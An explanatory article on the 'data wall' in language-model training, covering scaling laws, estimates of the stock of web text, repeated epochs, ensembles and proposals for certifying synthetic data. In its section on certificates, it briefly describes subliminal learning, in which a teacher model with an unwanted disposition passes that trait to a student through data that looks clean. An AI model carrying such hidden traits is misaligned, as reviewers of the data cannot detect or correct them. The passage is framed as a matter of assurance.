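# The data wall in AI training: getting more from each token and certifying synthetic data

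## Tokens, scaling laws and what the data wall means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, most of which people wrote and posted on the web. How good the model becomes depends largely on the computation a developer uses for training and the text available to train on. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, grows about fourfold a year. The data wall is the point at which the supply of usable human-made training data, not computation, limits how good models can become.

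Researchers disagree about whether developers will ever reach that point. Some expect human text to run out within years. Others think that more computation or better selection can stretch existing text, or that models can write their own training text. Critics of this last idea argue that training on model output does damage. A developer who trains on machine-written text also needs some way of knowing what is in it.

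### Tokens and loss

Language models process text in tokens, which are usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. The standard way to make them, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a body of text, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats until the list of symbols reaches a chosen size. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer has a list of 128,000 symbols. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) measured its average token at about 4.57 bytes of English. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token.

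During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list. The training program then changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

The penalty at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over all positions. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists as 10.373. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token.

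Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training, and lower is better. The text is held out because a model can memorise what it trains on. When Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, its validation loss fell at first and then rose.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, though performance does tend to improve as loss falls. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model with the best validation loss also beat their best conventionally trained model by 9% on average over three question-answering benchmarks. Still, most of the numbers in the debate about the data wall are losses, which measure capability only indirectly.

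### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022 developers mostly made their models larger and left the quantity of text alone. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Then a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the losses:

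$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows and the second as $D$ grows, but each further increase of the same size reduces the loss by less.

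The values the team published were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. They turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed; rounding had made things worse. The published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though the team itself had used 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

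$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its name, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the size term is about 0.08, the data term is a little under 0.08, and the predicted loss is 1.97. If the model grew without limit but trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term would shrink toward zero and the data term would not change, so the loss could not fall below 1.89. Under this law, any fixed amount of text has a minimum loss that increasing the model's size cannot reduce.

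### Why the demand for text doubles when computation quadruples

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and twice as many when the program works out how to adjust the parameters. Total computation is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A developer with a fixed $C$ can buy a big model and little text, or a small model and a lot of text. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues found at roughly $D = 20N$. Substituting $N = D/20$ gives

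$$C \approx 6 \cdot \frac{D}{20} \cdot D = 0.3\,D^2, \qquad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{C}{0.3}}$$

So the text that a compute-optimal run needs grows as the square root of its computation. Training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. With four times that computation, the best split doubles both, to 140 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion tokens. Computation for pretraining has been growing fourfold each year. After five years at that rate, a compute-optimal run would need 32 times as many tokens, while web text growing at 3% a year would have increased by 16%.

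The square root is an empirical finding. Minimising the law under a fixed budget makes the ratio $D/N$ vary as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives step by step. The ratio holds steady only because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ happen to be nearly equal. An earlier scaling study, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, found that data should grow only as $C^{0.27}$. Under that rule, a quadrupled budget needs 1.45 times the text, and a shortage would have been much further off.

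The direct test favoured the newer rule. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of large models.

It is less clear how far the rule extends. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds the square root again in Farseer, a separate collection of training runs. But *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the Farseer runs, shows that the Chinchilla formula misjudges the loss when text is scarce or very plentiful relative to model size, because it treats size and data as acting independently. The formula in *Skaling* lets the two interact, and at the scale of the largest training runs it predicts a best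 ratio of tokens to parameters that differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. The number 20 also depends on the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the ratio of *bytes* to parameters stays constant, so a tokenizer with longer tokens needs fewer of them per parameter.

Uncertainty about the right number of tokens per parameter, $r$, has a limited effect on when a data wall arrives, because the demand for text, $D = \sqrt{rC/6}$, grows only as the square root of $r$. If the right ratio were 5 and not 20, a given compute budget $C$ would need half the text, and with compute growing fourfold a year, any shortage would arrive one year later. Even a factor of 100 in $r$ changes the demand by a factor of ten, which would shift the shortage by a little over three years.

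### Departures from the recipe

"Compute-optimal" means the lowest loss for a given training budget. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers commonly *overtrain*: they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Kim and colleagues describe 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice where low running costs matter. At that ratio, Chinchilla's training budget would produce a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. The corrected law predicts a loss of 2.03 for this model, against 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is ten times the size. (The prediction is rough, since heavy overtraining is one of the cases where the formula is inaccurate.) The smaller model needs ten times as much text, so overtraining brings a data wall closer.

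An *epoch* is one full pass of training over a dataset. If a model trains for several epochs, it processes the same tokens repeatedly, but each counts only once towards the number of *unique tokens*. Our World in Data (2026) measures dataset size in unique tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the relation as $D = U \times$ epochs, where $D$ is the number of tokens processed and $U$ the number of unique tokens. Although Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, Hoffmann and colleagues kept their runs below one epoch overall, so the $D$ in their law in effect stands for fresh text, and repeated text needs separate scaling laws.

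*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model or group of models, the teacher. It can transfer what a large system has learned to a smaller one. Kim and colleagues trained eight models separately, averaged their predictions, and distilled them into a student one-eighth of the group's total size. The student kept 83% of the improvement.

*Synthetic data is* training data written by a model rather than a person. It may be a paraphrase of a web page, a worked solution to a mathematics problem, or a whole invented textbook. The model that generates it is again called the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student, whether or not anyone meant the student to imitate the teacher.

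Researchers usually report the *data efficiency* of a method for getting more from the same text, which is how many times more unique tokens a stated baseline recipe would need to reach the same loss. The figure depends heavily on the baseline. Kim and colleagues report 5.17 for their best method, measured against a standard recipe of larger models and repeated text. In a different experiment, they report 17.5 against the default way of training an existing model further on mathematical text. Xu and colleagues report only about 1.3 for their method, which hides random tokens in the input during training. But their baseline already included the strong weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising) that supplies part of Kim and colleagues' gain. A method that scores 1.3 against a good recipe could have scored far higher against a poor one, so the figures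 cannot be ranked against each other. Multiplying them together assumes that each method keeps its full gain when combined with the others, which has to be tested.

### The argument for a wall

With these terms in hand, the case for a data wall comes down to three premises:

1. More capable models need more tokens.
2. The stock of human text grows slowly.
3. Nothing else can take the place of human text.

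If all three hold and computation keeps growing, text eventually becomes the limiting factor. Hardly anyone disputes that human text grows slowly, but estimates of the total amount differ widely. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

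The Chinchilla law supports the claim that capability needs more tokens only for compute-optimal training on fresh text of fixed quality, and the wall argument leaves out all three conditions. Those who think computation can replace new text argue that training need not meet the first two, because a developer with spare chips can train larger models, or groups of models, for many epochs on the same unique tokens. Those who favour data selection argue that quality need not be fixed. They have some support from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found, in a result cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better.

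Optimists about synthetic data can accept that training needs tokens and that human text grows slowly, but they think synthetic data can replace human text. People who think training on model output is harmful are in effect defending the premise that nothing can replace it. In TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute warned that heavy reliance on synthetic data could lead to *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety when models repeatedly train on model output. He also pointed out that machine-written text is spreading across the web, where it can end up in training data without anyone choosing it.

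Only the strongest form of the view that human text is running out needs all three premises. Villalobos and colleagues, whose estimate is usually quoted in support of this view, accept that models need more data and that the supply of human text grows slowly, but they treat the lack of a substitute as temporary. They expected work on synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images and video, and data efficiency to succeed once text became scarce enough to justify the spending.

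### Four things a certificate could claim

If synthetic data is to replace human text, someone has to vouch for it. Elon Musk said on a livestream that AI training had already used up human knowledge, and added that it is hard to tell a hallucinated answer from a real one. Correctness is only one of the things a buyer or a regulator might want to know about a dataset. Here, a *certificate* is a stated claim about a dataset, together with the evidence and the error rate that support it. There are four possible kinds of claim, and evidence for one is generally not evidence for the others.

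The examples may be correct. A *verifier*, meaning a person, program or model that accepts or rejects examples before training, can check each example that has a known right answer. The error rate matters because the datasets are large. At a 1% error rate, a million examples contain ten thousand mistakes.

Certifying synthetic data could mean showing that training on it helps. A million correct two-digit additions won't improve a model that can already add. Usefulness depends on both the dataset and the model being trained, and like data efficiency, it needs a baseline, so the natural evidence is a comparison between models trained with and without the data.

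A third possible claim is that the data carries no hidden traits. The worry is *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. For example, a teacher with an unwanted disposition might write algebra solutions that are all correct and helpful to the student. A reviewer could read every solution and find nothing to object to, yet the student could still acquire the disposition.

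Finally, a certificate could record the data's *provenance*, meaning which model generated it and from what source text. Reading the data isn't enough to establish this, because two identical files can have different histories. A complete record also doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. But a developer who knows which model was the teacher knows which model's traits to look for in the student.

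## The view that human text is running out

People who expect a shortage of text point to a difference in growth rates. The datasets used to train language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the public web grows by at most about 10% a year. At these rates, the datasets must eventually catch up with the web, and the web's size affects only when that happens. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade".

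Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the study, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" on a finite resource. The comparison is slightly misleading because training on a web page doesn't use it up. Developers would run out of *additional* text. Once a single training run uses all the usable text, the next run has to use roughly the same text again, however much computation is available.

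### Counting the web

Outsiders can estimate how many pages Google's index holds from the number of results Google reports for a given word. Suppose a word appears on 1% of the pages in a representative sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it. The index then holds about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues made estimates this way with 100 words, some common and some rare, and the median estimate was 250 billion pages.

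An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so the indexed web holds roughly

$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or 440 trillion. The team put a range on each factor and simulated the product, which gave a slightly higher median of 510 trillion. They estimated several other stocks as well, all before any allowance for quality:

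| Stock | Tokens (trillions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | not given |

The figure for the whole web is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. The team estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of users in every other year, and added up the yearly totals.

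The growth rate is harder to estimate. Google's index has stayed at about the same size for a decade, even though people keep writing. Perhaps old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear, or Google caps the index, or the index misses much of the non-Western web. The team settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year. The choice has a limited effect, because doubling the rate from 10% to 20% for ten years would enlarge the stock by about as much as training datasets used to grow in a single year.

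### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web makes poor training material. There is no standard measure of quality, so the team used a working definition that one dataset is better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. They looked at how much text other researchers threw away to get their best results. In one experiment, the best model came from filtering a crawl down to 20% of its original size and then halving it. The team judged from such evidence that a developer could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model.

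A developer can also train on the same text more than once. The team estimated that repetition makes a dataset worth three to five times its size. Taking a middle value for each adjustment gives

$$510 \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

In their summary of the study, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The difference between 300 and 400 trillion is unimportant given an interval that wide. It is more important that these are *effective* tokens. Only about 75 to 100 trillion are unique, and the rest account for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Adding the benefit of several epochs to the 300 trillion would therefore count it twice.

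### When one run would use it all

In early 2024 the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens. Growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, around 2028. The full projection gives equal weight to this extrapolation and to a forecast that estimates dataset size from the computation developers are likely to have. Growth slows in the second forecast after about 2030, because electricity, chip production and money all limit computation. The median date for full use is still 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

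The interval spans only six years, even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, because data use grows so quickly. At 2.4-fold annual growth, ten times as much text would last only $\ln 10 / \ln 2.4 \approx 2.6$ years longer. If the web were twice as large as Epoch AI estimated, the date would be less than ten months later. This is the strongest part of the case, and it answers many objections about overlooked text.

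It also means the forecast depends heavily on demand. If datasets grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would take more than eight years to grow from 10 to 300 trillion tokens. The little that developers have disclosed fits the faster rate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, 2.4 times as many. But these are only two figures, from different companies, and Alibaba's total includes some synthetic text.

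### A forecast that has already moved

The 2024 study replaced an earlier one, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which put the median date for exhausting high-quality text in 2024. The earlier paper projected that low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

The early date came from the team's 2022 assumption that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better results than the curated collections. Because there is far more filtered web text, the estimate rose fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text for several epochs without much harm multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

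The estimate of the stock grew about thirtyfold in under two years and might grow again, but there is less room for a similar revision now, at least from the same source. If every token on the indexed web turned out to be worth training on, the stock would be about five times larger and would last a little under two years longer. Learning more from each token could add more than that, but it would be a change in method rather than a way of finding more text.

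Even in 2022, the team did not assume that running out of text would halt AI scaling. They polled colleagues and estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI scaling would stall for lack of data.

Public statements then became more dramatic. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said there was only one internet. A month later, Musk said in his livestream that human knowledge had been exhausted in 2024. Neither man gave a figure for the amount of text available. The largest dataset disclosed by then, which Alibaba used for its Qwen2.5 models, held up to 18 trillion tokens.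 That is less than a quarter of the unique usable text in Epoch AI's estimate, so the claim was premature as a statement about volume. It may have been closer to the truth for books, journalism and other text of the highest quality.

Epoch AI appears not to have revised its stock estimate since 2024, though it has updated its view of the consequences. Its 2025 report *AI in 2030* says general public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027", but that developers are unlikely to run out of data for large training runs because they can turn to synthetic data, images and video. According to Data Stewards, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports growing concern about peak data and cites the older projections of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, a period that has already begun.

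### How much computation the stock supports

Another way to state the limit is as the largest training run that the text can supply. With $r$ tokens per parameter, a run on $D$ tokens has $D/r$ parameters, and the formula $C \approx 6ND$ becomes

$$C \approx \frac{6D^2}{r}.$$

For 300 trillion tokens this gives:

| Training policy | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Computation (operations) | Epoch AI's date for full use |
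|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 15 trillion | $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ | 2028 |
| Overtrained 5 times | 100 | 3 trillion | $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ | 2027 |
| Overtrained 100 times | 2,000 | 150 billion | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for the compute-optimal case, because they use 400 trillion tokens in that case and compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. Their estimate for fivefold overtraining is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

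The largest training run Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A compute-optimal run on all the text would be 54 times larger, and a run with fivefold overtraining would be 11 times larger. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would reach the size of the overtrained run around the end of 2026 and the compute-optimal run around the start of 2028, close to the dates Epoch AI derived in 2024.

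Grok 4 also used more computation than the last row of the table requires, so a developer could already have trained a 150-billion-parameter model on the entire stock, though there's no sign that anyone has. Developers mostly reserve heavy overtraining for small models. The team estimated that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was overtrained by a factor of close to 100, and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of about 10.

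How far developers overtrain depends on how their customers respond to price and quality. The team modelled a company that divides a fixed amount of computation between training a model and running it, and chooses the model size, dataset and price that bring the most profit. Demand rises as the loss falls and drops as the price rises. If customers are only mildly sensitive to price (a 1% increase loses about 1.1% of demand), the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. If a 1% increase loses 2% of demand, low running costs matter more, and the company overtrains about fivefold. Under still stronger assumptions about price and quality, it overtrains about 100-fold. Nobody has measured these sensitivities well enough to choose between these cases.

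There are two reasons to think the real dates are later than the table implies. First, *AI in 2030* notes that developers spend a growing share of computation on post-training, which follows the initial training on raw text and needs much less web text. Grok 4's total computation therefore overstates how much text it needed. Second, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, which it attributes to a shortage of chips and to more efficient ways of turning computation into performance. In that article, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of $10^{27}$ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. If a shortage of chips limits training, the text will last longer even though the supply of text is no larger.

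### Blocked pages, licences and bought books

The estimate counts text on the public web, whether or not its owners allow training on it. Websites publish their rules for crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, in a file called robots.txt. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, examined 14,000 web domains in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Within a year, site owners had fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service put 45% of C4 off limits to crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for around a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

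These are large fractions, but by the conversion above, losing 28% of the stock brings the date forward by less than five months, and losing 45% by about eight. Obeying robots.txt is also voluntary, and a new rule doesn't erase the copies that crawlers made earlier. The restrictions mainly reduce the quality and freshness of the available text, because they are concentrated on well-maintained sites that publish new material.

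Licensing has the opposite effect, but again the volumes are small. Fortune described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure high-quality sources, and sometimes paying for them. The Epoch AI team counts about 600 billion tokens on Reddit, one of the best-known sellers, or roughly 0.1% of the indexed web.

Books would also add little text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which a US federal judge held to be fair use in June 2025. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so ten million books hold a little over one trillion. Google counted about 130 million distinct titles in 2010. Scanning all of them would yield some 16 trillion tokens, enough to postpone the date by two or three months. A developer who buys books in bulk gets good prose and a defensible legal position, but very little extra text.

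Epoch AI also estimated how much text a company could get by paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

A worldwide total also hides shortages in particular languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share holds for tokens, the indexed web has under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, and filtering would leave one or two trillion, far less than Llama 3's training set. This may overstate the shortage, since web indexes probably undercount non-Western text and a model can carry over much of what it learns from English. Still, a developer who wants knowledge recorded only in Chinese will reach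 the limit much sooner than 2028.

### Private messages, pictures and video

A common objection is that most of what people write is private and unused. Villalobos and colleagues agree about the quantity, estimating that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around one quadrillion tokens and messaging apps about the same. With a generous figure for the indexed web, the total could reach three quadrillion.

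They leave this text out for several reasons. Training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected that use, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are probably worse training data than web pages. The text also belongs to rival companies, so no single training run could include all of it. This last reason is weaker for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, although WhatsApp's encryption prevents Meta from reading the messages.

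Even if a developer overcame all of these obstacles, the team estimates that the whole private stock would delay a bottleneck by about a year and a half.

The results for images and video are similar. The team assumed that a picture, or one second of video, carries as much information as 30 tokens of text. That number is a compromise between an estimate of three and the hundreds of tokens that image-processing models typically use, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

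These side estimates also contain arithmetic errors. The team converts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but its own rule of 0.8 words per token gives 7. Its inputs for YouTube multiply out to about 300 trillion tokens, but the paper states 100 trillion. Correcting both would add about half a year for messages and a little over a year for video, if developers could use all of the data. The team didn't try to settle whether a model learns anything from a second of footage that it could have learned from 30 tokens of text, which is a more serious problem for the video estimate than the arithmetic.

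### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

By 2026, many people who worried about data had shifted their concern from the size of the web to what it lacks. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that advanced AI research requires skills that people learn over years of experience, such as designing experiments or running an enormous computing cluster. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks recording enough data to begin training would take months, and the first attempt would fail.

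Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI models, describes the same limit in hiring. To teach models to resist attacks, he needs experts at attacking them, and there are only so many to hire. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks this limit matters less. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, and an AI that had one would need only a little expert data.

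The spending suggests that developers take the shortage seriously. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computation. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) cites Snorkel AI, a company valued by investors at more than $3.5 billion that used to sell labelling tools and now sells finished expert datasets. The article's explanation is that web text is mostly about everyday life and entertainment and has little on medicine, law and manufacturing.

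The claim that expert knowledge is running out is different from Epoch AI's, and Epoch's projected dates don't apply to it. Nobody has estimated how many tokens of expert knowledge exist or how many a model needs, so there is no basis for projecting when demand will exceed supply. A developer could run short of expert knowledge with most of the web still unused, and another hundred trillion tokens of ordinary web pages wouldn't help.

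### What a fixed stock still allows

Suppose the text does run out in the sense Epoch AI means. A developer can still make the model larger and train it on the same tokens, which the team calls *undertraining*. The corrected Chinchilla law gives an idea of how far this goes. With $D$ fixed at 300 trillion, the part of the loss due to limited data is

$$\frac{2085.43}{(3 \times 10^{14})^{0.3658}} \approx 0.0106.$$

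The compute-optimal model for that much text has 15 trillion parameters, and its limited size adds another 0.0126 to the loss. Together, the limits on text and model size put the loss 0.0232 above the minimum, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Enlarging the model can remove only the 0.0126 that comes from its size.

A developer with unlimited text would need about 80 times as much computation to bring the total from 0.0232 down to 0.0106. This is what Villalobos and colleagues mean when they write that undertraining can deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. But undertraining is an inefficient use of computation. Using 100 times the computation entirely to increase size lowers the total to 0.0131, which the developer with unlimited text would reach with only about 25 times. The model would also have 1.5 quadrillion parameters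 and be extremely expensive to run. The team expects progress from undertraining to continue at a slowing rate for another three to six years before leveling off.

The law is unreliable at this scale because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models thousands of times smaller. It is also known to mispredict the loss when text is scarce relative to model size. The 0.0106 depends on the training recipe used for the fit as well as the amount of text, so a recipe that got more from each token would lower it.

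## The view that more computation can replace new text

Developers who have enough chips but too little text can use more computation to get more from each token. They can train for more epochs, train a larger model, or train many models on the same text and combine their predictions.

### What repeated text is worth

Most early large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and his co-authors measured how much repetition hurts performance. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

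They assumed that each repeat of a dataset is worth a fixed fraction, $1-\delta$, of the pass before it. The value of $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times is then a geometric series,

$$U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^R U,$$

which the team approximated with a smoother formula:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $D'$ is the *effective data*, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. $R$ is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs, and $R^{*}$ stands for $(1-\delta)/\delta$. A fit to 182 training runs gave $R^{*} \approx 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 94% of the one before. For four epochs, $R = 3$ and

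$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right)\right] \approx 3.7\,U.$$

The same calculation for other numbers of epochs gives:

| Epochs | Effective datasets | Value per token, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | approaches 0% |

There is good evidence that repeating text for a small number of epochs can replace new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock allows for repetition by a factor of three to five, which is in this range.

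The figure for 40 epochs is much less reliable. In the team's runs of 44 epochs, the loss started to rise midway through training, and the formula's predictions of it were far too low. In the formula, extra epochs can at worst have no effect, so when fitting it the team excluded the runs they had identified as harmed. They suspected that better *regularisation* (methods that reduce a model's memorisation of its training text) would prevent the rise.

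Even without it, they found that a single pass wastes a lot of text. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for one epoch has about 7 million parameters. The best results came from 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 epochs, which took around 7,000 times the computation and cut the loss by more than half.

### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues took up the problem of memorisation two years later. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. Their standard recipe used the best number of epochs they found for each model size and the usual weight decay of 0.1. Its lowest loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

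Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up. A pattern that appears in thousands of passages does this far more often than the exact wording of one sentence, so weight decay mostly removes memorised detail. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has seven for every token in this dataset, which gives it a lot of room to memorise. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest.

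With these settings, larger models were always better. The losses at four model sizes followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves its distance from 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters that distance is already down to about 0.04, so a single model has little left to gain from growing.

Researchers normally compare recipes that use the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues wanted to know which recipe would be best with unlimited computation, so they compared the levels at which the losses stop falling, called *asymptotes*. For a single model trained with strong weight decay, the loss approaches an asymptote of 3.43 as the model grows. The standard recipe has no asymptote because its loss eventually rises, so they used its lowest measured loss instead.

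### Many models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained each member on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting parameters and a different text order. Averaging tends to cancel out mistakes that only one member makes.

Kim and colleagues also borrow a theory from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li of why several small models might beat a large one. Text often contains more than one clue to the next word. A single model tends to learn one clue and neglect the others, while separately trained models learn different ones.

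The loss of an ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each approaches 3.34 as more models are added. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

The best training settings for a member of a large ensemble differ from those for a model used alone. With more epochs and less weight decay, each member memorised more of its training text and performed worse on its own, but the ensemble's loss asymptote fell to 3.27. Increasing the members' size as well as their number lowered it to 3.17.

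| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 1 |
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 (asymptote) | 2.29 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (asymptote) | not given |
| The same, with retuned members | 3.27 (asymptote) | not given |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 (asymptote) | 5.17 |

The team calculated the last column by training the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens and working out how much text it would need to match each asymptote. It would need about 1.03 billion tokens to reach 3.17, 5.17 times as many as the ensemble had.

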